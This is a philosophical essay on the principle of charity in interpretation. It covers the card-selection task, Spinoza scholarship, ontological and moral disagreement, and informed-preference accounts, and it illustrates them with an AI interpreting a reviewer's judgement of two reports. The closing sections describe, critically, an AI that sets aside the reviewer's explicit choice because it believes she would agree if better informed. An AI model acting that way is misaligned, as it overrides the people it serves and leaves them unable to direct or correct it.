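The dispute over the card task is about this. Many people shown the cards E, C, 5 and 4 turn over E and 5 to check that every vowel has an odd number behind it. Ludwig, citing a 1981 discussion by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, suggested that some of them had understood the rule differently.

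We can test this by working out which cards would be right on each understanding of the rule:

- If every vowel must have an odd number behind it, the right cards are E and 4.
- If every odd number must have a vowel behind it, the right cards are 5 and C, because an odd number behind the C would break the rule.
- If both must hold, all four cards need turning over.

E and 5 is the wrong choice every time. A determined interpreter could still defend it by supposing that the subject also took the rule to be only about the sides facing up. In that case a vowel showing must have an odd number behind it, an odd number showing must have a vowel behind it, and the other two cards don't matter. This makes the subject's reasoning perfect, but only by attributing two misunderstandings to her, and an interpreter can usually find another if two aren't enough.

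The philosopher Stephen Stich raised this kind of worry about Daniel Dennett's view that a system's beliefs are, in general, the ones it ought to have. *A New Approach to Charity* reports Stich's complaint that this view would leave us with "no coherent way to describe our cognitive shortcomings", or to describe how we learn to overcome them. The same complaint applies to anyone who explains every wrong answer by finding a different task that the subject got right. If all mistakes are explained this way, a logic teacher can correct her students' understanding of her instructions but not their reasoning.

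Ludwig doesn't go that far. He distinguishes what people can do from what they do on a particular occasion, and explains why inattention would lead them to neglect the 4. We usually reason forwards from an "if" sentence, here from a vowel to an odd number, and seldom backwards, from the lack of an odd number to the lack of a vowel. An inattentive person will therefore look first at the cards that seem to let her reason forwards. Subjects understand the mistake when someone explains it to them, which suggests that they made an error by their own standards.

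Their agreement afterwards isn't conclusive, because someone who had misunderstood the rule would also accept the correction. The experimenter could learn more by asking each subject, before she chooses, which combinations would break the rule. If she lists only a vowel with an even number, she has understood it, and not picking the 4 is a mistake in reasoning. If she also lists a consonant with an odd number, she has taken the rule to apply in both directions. The experimenter could then tell her that consonants may have any number behind them and let her choose again. If she now picks E and 4, she had probably misunderstood the rule, but if she still picks E and 5, her choice needs another explanation.

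The person's performance on other tasks also provides evidence. Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett argued that researchers can establish empirically that someone regularly uses a rule of thumb that departs from standard logic, then use that rule to explain her behavior. If Ludwig's explanation is right, the people who ignore the 4 should also tend to neglect backward reasoning elsewhere, even when nobody could misunderstand the wording. If they neglect it only when the wording is ambiguous, misunderstanding becomes the better explanation.

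Someone may also break a rule of logic on purpose. Thagard and Nisbett's example is a passage in which Hegel wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. They point out that Hegel used the German words for "and" and "not" in familiar ways, and they think a charitable translator who removed the contradiction would fail to take him seriously. A subject in the card task might welcome being corrected, but Hegel wouldn't have, because he was рejecting a law of logic to argue that change is paradoxical.

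### Who counts as "we"

Grandy's principle depends on what "we" would think, so applying it requires deciding who "we" includes. An interpreter who asks how most people would do on the card task will expect mistakes, while a logician who asks how she would do will expect E and 4, and may look for a misunderstanding when she sees any other answer.

Dennett distinguished two ways of attributing beliefs and desires. A normative interpreter attributes those a creature ought to have in its circumstances, while a projective interpreter attributes those she thinks she would have herself. Dennett recommended predicting a chess computer's next move by working out what a good move would be, given the information the computer has. For a weak player, this works better than projection, which would lead her to expect the computer to make her own blunders. Against another beginner, projection would be more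 accurate, because beginners often don't make good moves. Grandy's principle is projective. Lewis's is closer to normative, since he asked what would be reasonable for a person with Karl's history.

An interpreter who imagines herself in someone else's position may still keep all her own opinions. *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation* (Stevens, 2025) distinguishes two ways that people arguing with each other can be charitable. With egocentric charity, the interpreter looks for a reading that makes the argument strong by her own standards. With emic charity, a term borrowed from anthropology, she looks for one that makes it strong by the arguer's standards, which means learning about his experiences, feelings and commitments.

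Stevens thinks that each does harm when used alone. Egocentric charity can replace the arguer's reason with one the interpreter already had, and the arguer may no longer recognise the argument. If the reviewer says "It's incomplete" and the AI cares about making reports easy to read, it might think she is asking for clearer headings.

The trouble with emic charity is less obvious. In Stevens's example, you have angered a poisonous snake in the desert. You believe that running will save you, so you have a reason to run. But this snake attacks moving targets, so you ought to stand still. An emically charitable interpreter understands why you want to run but doesn't ask whether running is a good idea. Stevens objects that this treats the arguer as an object of study instead of someone whose reasons might be good ones. An AI could trace the reviewer's complaint to an unpleasant audit two years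 ago and record it as a fact about her, without checking whether the report really is incomplete.

Under Stevens's remedy, complex charity, the interpreter first works out what the arguer's reason is from his point of view, then asks whether it could be a reason for her too. If she could accept the argument only by changing what he meant, she has found an objection to it and should say so. She could also ask him what he meant, but Stevens notes that people can't always put their argument better than they did the first time, and that an interpreter won't ask unless she has already noticed more than one reading. For example, an AI that is sure the reviewer wants clearer headings won't ask whether she meant something else.

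Projection is a more basic problem for an interpreter that isn't human. An AI that processes every word of a report doesn't overlook footnotes as a tired person does. If it asks what it would have noticed in the reviewer's place, it will find that it would have seen the sales figure, so it will conclude that she saw it too and marked the report down for some other reason, perhaps because she values completeness. In trying to follow the principle of humanity, the AI ends up assuming that she is right about the facts.

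Stich, following Christopher Cherniak, described people who find our hard inferences easy and our easy ones hard. Ludwig doubts that this description makes sense, because these people would need our concepts to draw those inferences, and we wouldn't say that someone had a concept if she couldn't recognise the simplest inferences involving it. If he is right, an AI that has the concept of a page must agree with the reviewer that nine pages are more than two. The AI and the reviewer could still differ greatly on harder tasks, such as noticing that two figures seven pages apart are inconsistent.

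But the AI doesn't have to project. Jackman mentions a rival account of how people understand each other, in which they use an implicit theory of how human minds work instead of imagining themselves in another's place. An AI could likewise learn from records how often people miss footnotes, though it would then have to decide which people to count. Statistical models of human bias use this sort of information.

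Suppose the AI gives a 10% chance to the reviewer's valuing completeness enough to prefer the long report. If she does, she will certainly mark the short one as worse. If she doesn't, she will do so only if she misses the footnote. (This leaves out slips and unusual uses of "worse".) When 30% of readers miss footnotes, the probability that she values completeness, given her mark, is

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.27.

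If she is an accountant, and only 2% of accountants miss footnotes, the same calculation gives about 0.85. If the AI uses its own rate of zero, the result is 1. The same mark can therefore count as a probable oversight or as proof of what she values, depending on whether "we" means readers, accountants or the AI. If the AI had records of her reading habits, they would be better than any of these rates.

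The table compares the four explanations of her mark under two kinds of charity and under humanity. It assumes the AI thinks the short report is better overall but less ready to send, and knows how often people in her position miss footnotes or press the wrong button.

| Explanation of the mark | Charity that makes her statement true | Charity that makes her choice rational and well informed | Humanity |
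|---|---|---|---|
| By "worse" she means further from ready to send | Favours it, because the AI agrees that the short report is less ready | Allows it, because she has sensibly answered the question as she understood it | Favours it only if she, or people in her job, use the word that way |
| She missed the figure in the footnote | Counts against it, though Davidson would allow it as an explicable error | Counts against it, because a well-informed reviewer would know the figure was there | Favours it, because people often overlook footnotes |
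| She pressed the wrong button | Gives no support, because the mark doesn't express what she believes | Counts against it, because the mark doesn't serve her aims | Allows it for a single mark, but hardly for three in a row |
| She values completeness more than the AI supposed | Counts against it, because the AI thinks the short report is better | Favours it, because she knew the facts and chose what she wanted | Favours it if her work or her past gives her a reason to want completeness |

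## Can charity make a real disagreement disappear?

If the reviewer marked the short report as worse because she values completeness, an AI that tries to make her statement true may miss this and take her to mean only that the report was less ready to send, as the AI already believes. Critics of charity suspect that something similar happens whenever a charitable interpreter meets someone who disagrees with her. Their suspicion amounts to an argument:

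1. A charitable interpreter prefers readings on which the speaker is right.
2. The interpreter judges what is right.
3. For most apparent disagreements, there is some reading on which the speaker agrees with the interpreter.
4. So a charitable interpreter will tend to find agreement where there is none.

Only some versions of charity give an interpreter a general reason to make people agree. *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?* (Dogramaci 2021) distinguishes Truth-Max, which interprets a person so as to maximise her true beliefs, from Rationality-Max, which interprets her so as to maximise the rationality of her beliefs and actions. Two doctors who have seen different test results can reasonably reach opposite diagnoses, so an interpreter who follows Rationality-Max has no general reason to make them agree.

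The second premise is largely correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson's interpreter looks for beliefs that are true "by our lights" wherever this is plausible. Evidence can always overturn a particular attribution of belief, but on Davidson's account it can't overturn the principle of charity, because every interpretation presupposes it. An interpreter who has wrongly found agreement can therefore correct that reading and still start by looking for agreement the next time.

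The third premise is doubtful, and one reason comes from Hirsch, an enthusiastic user of charity. *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense* (Hirsch, 2005) describes a friend who insists that a ball thrown into the air hits the ground much faster than it left the hand. We could try to find a meaning for "much faster" that makes him right, but it would also have to fit everything else he says about speed. A simple experiment would also get him to withdraw the claim. If the claim had been true in his sense, withdrawing it would be a mistake, so the reading wouldn't be charitable. Hirsch thinks most disputes are like this. He says we have no idea how to interpret both sides as right about whether God exists or whether there is life on other planets.

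But Hirsch wants a reading that fits everything a speaker says or would say. A reading that fits a single remark is much easier to find, and taking "worse" in one unusual sense was enough to turn the reviewer's mark into agreement. The argument is therefore strongest against an interpreter who tries to make statements true and has heard little from the speaker.

### Shared belief as a background

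Davidson rejected the charge that charity hides disagreement. He argued that people can disagree only against a background of shared beliefs, so an interpreter must assume widespread agreement to identify any disagreement.

Suppose one doctor says a drug lowers blood pressure and another denies it. They get the same readings from the same cuffs and agree about which are high. An interpreter could count the second doctor as right by supposing he means something else by "blood pressure", but would then have to count him as wrong about hundreds of readings. Because the doctors share these beliefs about blood pressure, they mean the same thing by the phrase, and their disagreement about the drug is real.

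Davidson's reply doesn't stop interpreters from explaining away some disagreements, though. It requires a large background of agreement, and an interpreter who explains away one more dispute only adds to that background. The doctors' dispute was hard to explain away because they did so much else with the phrase. An interpreter has less evidence against explaining a dispute away when a word appears in only a few surviving texts, or when the two sides differ over most of the things they apply it to. Interpreters of old books, metaphysics and morals often face one of these conditions.

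### Making Spinoza agree with his readers

Baruch Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher, held that there is only one substance and that everything else is a "mode" of it. Scholars disagree about what he meant by this. One suggestion is that modes are what philosophers now call tropes. A trope is a property as it occurs in one particular thing, such as the redness of this apple rather than redness in general.

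Melamed (2013), in *Charitable Interpretations and the Political Domestication of Spinoza*, describes how the philosopher Jonathan Bennett responded to the suggestion that Spinoza's modes are tropes. In 1984 Bennett wrote that tropes "are nonsense" and that we shouldn't interpret the modes that way. By 2001 he had decided that there was nothing wrong with tropes, and he argued that the modes were tropes. Melamed admires Bennett for changing his mind, but asks why this should have changed what Spinoza said in a book published in 1677.

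Melamed thinks historians of philosophy use charity to make real disagreements disappear all the time. When a great philosopher says something modern readers find unacceptable, they can't believe that such a great mind would say anything so foolish, so they attribute a different claim to the philosopher, sometimes the opposite one.

Jonathan Schaffer, a contemporary metaphysician, uses charity to decide which of two kinds of monism to attribute to Spinoza and other historical monists. On the radical view, exactly one concrete thing exists. On the milder view, many things exist, but they are all parts of the universe and depend on it. Schaffer prefers the milder reading if their texts allow it, because the radical view conflicts with obvious truths, such as that a person has two hands. Melamed replies that Spinoza often argued that parts come before the wholes they make up. The charitable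 reading would therefore make Spinoza more sensible by giving him a view about wholes that he seems to have rejected.

Edwin Curley and Gregory Walski propose a more cautious rule, which is not to attribute a tremendously implausible view to a great, dead philosopher without fairly strong evidence from his texts. Melamed replies that nobody should attribute any view to anyone without such evidence. That goes slightly too far, because it is reasonable to ask for more evidence that someone held a view when people like him were unlikely to hold it. But judging that likelihood means considering what Spinoza would have found plausible, as an interpreter following the principle of humanity would. Curley and Walski's rule relies instead on what seems implausible to modern readers. Melamed says he has no intuition either way about their example, whether ours is the only possible world.

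The same habit affects the reading of Spinoza's politics. The historian Jonathan Israel traces modern values, including toleration, democracy and sexual equality, to Spinoza and his followers. Melamed checks this claim against the texts. Spinoza would have let minority religions build as many houses of worship as they liked, as long as the buildings were small and scattered, while the national religion had large and magnificent temples. He also wrote that women do not by nature have equal right with men. Melamed grants that Israel's claims have some basis, since Spinoza gave democracy qualified support. But an interpreter who follows the principle of humanity has no reason to explain away Spinoza's view of women, because it isn't surprising that a man of the 1670s held it.

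An agreement may also be shallower than it looks. Some readers praise Leibniz for holding, two centuries before Einstein, that space and time are relative. But his reasons were different from Einstein's, and he didn't believe in a maximum speed. Melamed calls the agreement a coincidence.

Melamed thinks this kind of charitable interpretation deprives readers of the chance to meet well-argued positions that conflict with their own. Readers who want to study a view that is fashionable now can read its living defenders, but, as Melamed writes, "I need Spinoza in order to examine Spinoza's views."

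### Hirsch on what objects exist

Hirsch uses charity to argue that many living philosophers are only arguing about words, even though they, unlike Spinoza, can object to how they are interpreted.

Hirsch begins with an acquaintance who claims that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. He imagines a community just like ours except that everyone talks as she does. If "cup" meant the same in their language as in ours, they would all be looking straight at glasses and misjudging them for no apparent reason. It is far more plausible that their word also covers glasses and that what they say is true. Hirsch counts a dispute as verbal when each side's sentences would be true in the language of an imagined community that always talked like that side. The only remaining question is which of the two languages is ordinary English.

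He then applies this to a dispute between two American philosophers. Roderick Chisholm held that an object can't survive the replacement of any of its parts. David Lewis held that any two objects make up a third, and that a thing that lasts through time has a separate part for each period during which it exists. Suppose a room contains a brown pencil and a pink ball. On Lewis's view, the room also contains an object that is first brown and later pink, made up of an early part of the pencil and a later part of the ball. Chisholm would deny that there is such an object.

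Hirsch imagines two communities, one that talks like Chisholm and one that talks like Lewis. Someone who agrees with Chisholm could take Lewis's community to mean only that something in the room is brown and that later something in the room is pink, which nobody disputes. Someone who agrees with Lewis could take Chisholm's community to be using "something" in a restricted sense that leaves out pencil-ball mixtures, much as "There's no beer" usually leaves out the beer in other people's fridges. Chisholm's community could still describe any fact that Lewis's describes by mentioning such a mixture, by talking about objects paired with times. Each community would then be speaking the truth in its own language.

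Neither imagined community speaks ordinary English, in which pencils survive being sharpened and nobody counts pencil-ball mixtures as things. Chisholm and Lewis both claimed to be speaking plain English, so Hirsch concludes that both are wrong. Charity removes the dispute between the two communities, but when it is extended to ordinary speakers, it counts against both philosophers.

Hirsch interprets the imagined communities rather than Chisholm and Lewis themselves, so his argument doesn't show that the two secretly agreed. He also deliberately leaves open what the woman who calls glasses "cups" means by the word herself. Since she speaks English with everyone else, she may mean what they mean and have a false belief, like Burge's patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. If so, we do disagree with her, though only about which things the word covers.

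Sider (2014), in *Hirsch's Attack on Ontologese*, offers two defences of the metaphysicians. The first is that charity isn't the only thing that determines meaning. Some words, such as "charge" in physics, "carve at the joints", which means they pick out real divisions in nature, while words like "sofa" don't. If "there is" has a meaning that carves at the joints, it might have that meaning in English even if most of what ordinary speakers say about objects would then be false.

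Sider's second defence, which he now prefers, concedes that Hirsch may be right about English. Metaphysicians could then hold their debate in a language Sider calls Ontologese, which is English except that "there is" has whatever joint-carving meaning is available. Hirsch objected that speakers can't control how charitably others should interpret them. He compared the proposal to a religious community announcing that its religious statements deserve more charity than its other ones.

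Sider replies with an example from physics. Some physicists are discussing whether simultaneity is transitive, meaning that two events that are each simultaneous with a third must be simultaneous with each other. Somebody points out that the ordinary meaning of "simultaneous" may make this true by definition. The physicists would set the point aside, because they want to know about the structure of time, and they could agree to use the word without that part of its ordinary meaning. Sider thinks they would succeed, so speakers must be able to suspend charity in limited ways. *Ontological Disagreements, Reference, and Charity* mentions a stronger reading of Sider, on which people doing metaphysics shouldn't observe charity at all, but his example requires only the limited suspension.

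The physicists' case is convincing. When people say what they are trying to argue about, an interpreter should treat this as evidence of what they mean. But their intentions can't guarantee that there is anything to argue about. Sider's defence works only if nature has a joint for "there is" to pick out, and he accepts that if it doesn't, some view like Hirsch's may well be correct. So charity alone can't settle whether Chisholm and Lewis had a real dispute.

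### Charity about values

Davidson extended charity from beliefs to values in some of the essays in *Problems of Rationality*. He thought we can make sense of a person's desires only if we find that she wants many of the things we can see a point in wanting. As with beliefs, differences in value are intelligible only against a background of shared values. This seems plausible for very basic values, such as avoiding pain, but it doesn't settle how an interpreter should handle a particular moral disagreement. Moral words are also especially easy to reinterpret, because people can disagree about how to apply them in so many cases.

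In a well-known example from the English philosopher R. M. Hare, a missionary arrives on an island of cannibals who, like him, use the word "good" for praise. He applies it to people who are meek and gentle, and they apply it to people who collect a lot of scalps. If the word meant whatever its users apply it to, the missionary and the islanders would both be right and would not be disagreeing. Hare thought they obviously do disagree, and concluded that "good" has the same meaning for both. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) discuss the example in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, but reject the stereotype it relies on.

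Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons later developed a more careful version called Moral Twin Earth. As *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* explains, it closely follows a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. On Putnam's Twin Earth, the stuff people call "water" is XYZ, a different substance from H2O. Our word refers to H2O and theirs to XYZ because those are the substances each community has been dealing with. If we said "Water is H2O" and they said "Water isn't H2O", we wouldn't be contradicting each other.

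Horgan and Timmons imagined a planet whose people use "right" and "wrong" to evaluate actions much as we do, but whose use of the words depends on a different property. Williams's *Normative Reference Magnets* describes two communities, Utilitas and Kantopia. People in Utilitas blame anyone who fails to produce as much pleasure as possible, while Kantopians blame anyone who acts in a way that they couldn't will as a general law. A Kantopian says that it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save many lives, and a citizen of Utilitas says that it isn't. An interpreter who maximises truth could make both of them right by giving "wrong" two meanings. To many philosophers this seems to miss the point, because the two seem to disagree about killing, unlike speakers who merely use "water" for different substances.

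Philosophers disagree about how far to trust this reaction. Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, defend it against a critic who argues that such intuitions are unreliable. Dogramaci has no firm intuition about remote communities and cites studies suggesting that many people don't see a real disagreement in such cases.

Williams thinks a better kind of charity explains the reaction. In his view, the correct interpretation of a person is the one on which she responds best to the reasons she has. His example is Sally, who believes after careful thought that an action is wrong whenever it fails to maximise pleasure. She judges that Harry's cheating in an exam was wrong and blames him for it unless he has an excuse, but she doesn't blame him for his tactical voting, which she judges wasn't wrong.

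Suppose the Kantopians are right about morality and Sally's theory is false. If her word "wrong" meant "fails to maximise pleasure", most of her statements about wrongness would be true. But she would then be blaming people directly for failing to maximise pleasure, which on this assumption isn't a good reason to blame anyone. If her word means wrong, it makes sense for her to blame people for what she judges to be wrong, even though she is often mistaken about which actions are wrong. Williams therefore chooses the second interpretation, on which Sally and the Kantopians disagree.

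The argument doesn't depend on Kant being right. If morality required maximising pleasure, the Kantopians' word would still mean "wrong" by the same reasoning, and they would be the ones who were mistaken. An interpreter's moral opinions therefore affect who she thinks is mistaken, but she can recognise the disagreement whichever side she takes. This gives her a considerable advantage over an interpreter who maximises truth.

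Williams accepts that there are exceptions, such as Suzy, but thinks people like her are rare. Suzy has an unshakeable rule of inferring "this is wrong" directly from "this fails to maximise pleasure", and she also blames people for whatever she calls wrong. One interpretation makes her rule unreasonable, and the other makes her blaming unreasonable. Nothing determines which of the two she means, so it is indeterminate whether she disagrees with a Kantopian.

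Dogramaci thinks they are common. A person who eats a pork chop doesn't consult a moral theory before deciding it's fine, and many people who condemn gay sex, he says, do so without any reasoning. He also doubts that Sally's false moral belief can be rational, since some philosophers hold that a person with a false moral belief has usually failed to respond to her evidence. Williams assumes that people can be reasonably mistaken about morality, and his argument is much weaker if they can't. The point about quick judgements is less damaging, because someone may judge immediately and still change her mind when she hears a good argument, whereas Suzy would never give up her rule.

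Dogramaci welcomes the conclusion that Horgan and Timmons wanted to avoid. If *n* groups all disagree about morality and none has special reason to trust its own judgement, each has at most a 1-in-*n* chance of being right. He calls this a moral lottery, and he avoids it by denying that the groups disagree. He suggests that when an Aztec says that cutting out a victim's heart is permissible and an ancient Egyptian says that it isn't, they are using different concepts and may both be right.

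This is the result we should expect from the four-step argument. Dogramaci began with moral views he considered obvious, and charity lets him keep them no matter how many communities seem to reject them. That doesn't make him wrong, because he has general reasons for thinking that beliefs get their content this way. He also limits the result to separate communities. A person normally means by a moral word what the people around her mean, so a racist congressman doesn't get a concept of his own that makes his statements true. But Dogramaci admits that the boundaries between communities are hard to draw, and an interpreter who draws one is deciding which people disagree with her and which only mean something different by their words.

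Even where Williamson is right about meaning, a conflict remains. According to *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), people who used some alternative to our normative concepts could have only true beliefs in those terms and still do the wrong thing by acting on them. A visitor who knew what counts as "wrong" in Kantopia and what counts as "wrong" in Utilitas would still have to decide whether to kill one person to save many.

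### Disagreeing about how to use a word

Suppose two members of a town council argue about whether a family is poor. They agree about the family's income, rent and debts. One uses "poor" for people who can't afford food and heating, and the other uses it for people who can't afford what most of their neighbours have. On a charitable reading, each says something true. But the council gives free school meals to the children of poor families, so the definition it uses determines which children get them.

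Plunkett and Sundell call this kind of dispute a metalinguistic negotiation. Each speaker uses the word "poor", rather than talking about it, in a way that presses the other to use it similarly, often without noticing. They disagree about how to use the word for the purpose at hand, and that disagreement can be as serious as any other.

This undermines Hare's argument, because he moved from the fact that two people disagree to the conclusion that they mean the same thing. Plunkett and Sundell later wrote in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* that this step needs substantial further argument. The same point also undermines the fourth step of the argument against charity. An interpreter may be right that two people mean different things by "poor" or "wrong" and still have no grounds for saying they agree. She has to check whether they disagree about how to use the word.

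Not every moral disagreement is a negotiation over how to use a word. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a real dispute about values. It is hard to see what the Aztecs and the Egyptians could have been negotiating, since they never met and had no word in common. And two people could argue about whether a glass is a cup just to decide how to label a kitchen cupboard, without disagreeing about anything they value.

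### Testing a reading that removes a disagreement

Bennett's change of mind suggests a first test, which is to change only the interpreter's opinion and see whether the reading changes too. A change in the reading isn't always a fault, so the question is how much of the reading depends on the interpreter's opinion. Clever people are somewhat more likely to hold defensible views than nonsensical ones, so a reader who comes to think that tropes make sense has some reason to think it more likely that Spinoza believed in them.

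Suppose a reader gives the trope reading a 5% chance before looking at the texts, but would give it 50% if she approved of tropes. If the texts are three times as likely on the trope reading as on its rivals, her final probability is about 14% in the first case and 75% in the second, so her conclusion depends on her own opinion of tropes. If the texts are a hundred times as likely, the probabilities are 84% and 99%, and she should accept the reading either way. An AI could run the same check on the reviewer's mark by asking how it would interpret "worse" if it had already believed that the reviewer preferred long reports.

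Another test is to ask the speaker whether the proposed reading is what she meant. The AI could ask the reviewer whether she only meant that the short report was less ready to send. If she says no, the AI can maintain that they agree about the reports only by supposing that she is wrong about her own meaning, which is not very charitable. It can't discount her answer by saying that she would accept the reading if she were better informed, because that claim needs its own evidence. A yes is weaker evidence, since people sometimes accept a paraphrase out of politeness or haste. If the author is dead, an interpreter can look for passages where he rejects the view attributed to him, as Melamed did with Spinoza's remarks on parts and wholes.

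A speaker's refusal isn't conclusive either, since the woman who thinks glasses are cups would probably insist that she is talking about cups and not about the word. Hirsch's point about retraction provides a partial test. Suppose someone says there are 146 coins on a table that holds eighteen rows of seven. If she counts them, she will find 126 and take back her claim, so the dispute was about the coins. The woman with the glass would take back her claim only on learning how other people use "cup", and Hirsch doesn't count withdrawals of that kind. People who would withdraw a claim because of new facts have a real disagreement with those who deny it, but people who wouldn't may have one too. The citizens of Utilitas and Kantopia, for example, could agree on every non-moral fact and still not change their minds.

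In such cases, it helps to restate the dispute without the contested word and see whether anything is left to decide. Chisholm and Lewis can agree that something brown was in the room and later something pink, and unless Sider is right about nature's joints, there may be nothing more for them to settle. But the councillors still have to decide which children get free meals. In the reviewer's case, the AI could finish both reports and ask her, without using the word "worse", which one she would send to their readers. If she chooses the long one and the AI would have chosen the short one, they disagree about the reports, whatever she meant by her original mark.

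## Overriding people in the name of what they would want if better informed

Suppose the reviewer is asked which report she would send to their readers, and she chooses the long one. The AI would have sent the short one and accepts that they disagree, but it can still set her choice aside. It reasons that she has never seen how few readers get past page two, that she would choose the short report if she had, and that she therefore really wants the short report. The AI has understood her words and credited her with sensible aims, but it has still returned to its own opinion, and it can attribute any further objection to the same ignorance.

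This way of explaining away dissent is hard to object to because it is sometimes right. If readers do stop at page two, and she would change her mind if told, the AI would serve her badly by sending out nine pages without telling her. A person's idealised preference is what she would want if she were better informed and reasoned well. An AI goes wrong when it treats its guess at that preference as her actual wish.

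### Six things an AI could follow

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel distinguishes six things designers might want an AI to follow. Suppose the reviewer writes "Make it longer" under the short report.

- **Instructions.** The AI does what she tells it to do, so it might add seven pages of padding.
- **Expressed intentions.** The AI does what she means it to do, which is probably to add the missing tables.
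- **Revealed preferences.** The AI does what her behaviour shows she prefers. If she has approved only long reports all year, it writes long ones without being told.
- **Informed preferences.** The AI does what she would want if she were rational and informed. If readers stop at page two, it might keep the report short.
- **Interests.** The AI does what is objectively best for her, and might suggest that she leave the report until morning and get some sleep.
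- **Values.** The AI does what it morally ought to do, as she or her society sees it. It might refuse to hide a figure that investors need.

Gabriel finds problems with having an AI follow a person's instructions, intentions or behaviour. Instructions taken literally can harm the person who gave them, as when King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. A person's intentions may rest on false information. Her behaviour may reflect addiction, or ignorance of the harm she is doing herself. People who have had few opportunities may also have learned to want little, so an AI that followed their choices would go on giving them little.

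Informed preferences avoid many of these errors, but the AI must apply what Gabriel calls a "corrective lens" to the preferences it observes. With the first three targets, it could point to something the reviewer had said or done, but now it relies on a claim about what she would say or do in circumstances that have never arisen. A well-informed person may also still want to hurt herself or others. Gabriel favours moral principles that combine several of the targets, for instance by letting people direct an AI as they like unless this would harm someone else.

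### The better-informed self

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi describes a man called Ron who has pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron asks for medicine B because he believes it is the best, when in fact it would do nothing for him. Harsanyi distinguishes Ron's actual preference, which is for B, from his informed preference, which he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Ron's informed preference is for A, so Harsanyi calls his preference for B mistaken. He thought that ethics and welfare economics should be based on people's informed preferences, but acknowledged that nobody can observe these directly.

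The philosopher Peter Railton gives the example of Lonnie, who is travelling abroad, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, though he can't tell, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines an adviser, Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie and his situation and makes no mistakes about how to achieve his aims. Lonnie-Plus would probably say that, in Lonnie's place, he would want himself to want clear liquids.

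Railton asks this indirect question because becoming fully informed changes what a person needs. A fully informed reviewer would need neither report, since she would already know every figure in both. But she could still say which one she would want if she had only her original knowledge.

Norlin (1995) calls this better-informed self an "Ideal Advisor" in a review of work by Connie Rosati, who criticised such accounts. Rosati argued that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Lonnie-Plus passes this test easily, because he and Lonnie both want Lonnie to feel better. But someone who had absorbed every fact about her life and the lives she might have led might no longer care about the same things. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) focuses on intrinsic interests, which are good for a person without serving any other interest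 of hers. Lonnie can learn how to feel better from facts about dehydration, but not why he should want to.

Other critics suspect that the procedure relies on a prior view about what people ought to want. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) reports an argument by the philosopher David Enoch about a watch. We put new batteries in a watch because there is a correct time for it to match. If the time were whatever the watch read, we would have no such reason to replace them. Similarly, if a person's wants determine what is good for her, it is hard to see why anyone would correct them unless he already had a view about what she ought to want.

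Sobel replies that information gives a person an accurate idea of what her options would be like. Someone finding out which ice cream she likes best might cleanse her palate between flavours, and the people running the test needn't prefer any particular flavour. He adds that anyone who wanted to rig the result would be unlikely to choose a procedure whose result is so hard to know.

This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't protect the reviewer. The person in Sobel's example actually eats the ice cream, whereas the AI can't observe what the reviewer's fully informed self would choose and has to estimate it. An AI that is confident in its own view will tend to conclude that she would share it.

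Harsanyi held that a person's own considered judgement settles what their informed preference is. If a drug addict decides, after thinking carefully about the facts, that he would be better off without the drug, then giving it up is his informed preference, even if he keeps relapsing. If he decides with equal care that he would be better off continuing, we have to accept that too. Most people dying in great pain would want strong painkillers, but Freud refused them because he would rather "think in torment" than be unable to think clearly. An interpreter who considered only what a well-informed patient would normally want would have overruled him.

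Harsanyi did make an exception for what he called spurious preferences, which include tastes that people persuade themselves they have because they are fashionable. Such tastes exist, but the exception is easy to abuse. If an AI suspects that the reviewer has only persuaded herself that she likes thorough reports, she can't disprove it by denying it, because people deny this whether or not it is true.

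### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the idea to the whole of humanity. He began with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond hidden in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B, and that simply handing him box A wouldn't help him.

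He proposed that the first superintelligent AI should start from humanity's volition, which he defined as what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster", came closer to our own idea of a good person, and had matured together for longer. The last condition means the AI should also work out how people would influence one another as they learned.

Only the first of these changes supplies facts. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, and says he is doing it to stop Steve hurting people. An AI that could read his mind finds that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the killing out of Fred's volition, although no single fact would necessarily make Fred give up the plan today.

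He called this gap between a person and his volition "distance". The distance is short if the person would readily agree once someone explained, as Fred would about the diamond. It is medium if he would need long education and argument before the answer seemed obvious, and long if he would find his own volition incomprehensible.

People might still want different things after this extrapolation. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI act where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agreed and there was no strong opposition, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about something specific. It would leave people's options open where the future depended on decisions they had not yet made. If their wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it would stop or call a programmer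 instead of guessing. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a later version, in which the AI acts only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes agree. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, even if they never agreed about pizza toppings.

Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky demoted the rules about degrees of agreement to possible additions because he worried that they would make the AI's starting design too hard to change.

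The rules also protect only the disagreements that survive extrapolation. If the AI predicts that the reviewer would agree after enough education, it will count her as agreeing while she still objects. Yudkowsky saw this danger in human interpreters. He thought that people helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily accept, because we are bad at such predictions and too fond of running other people's lives. He wrote that if Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests.

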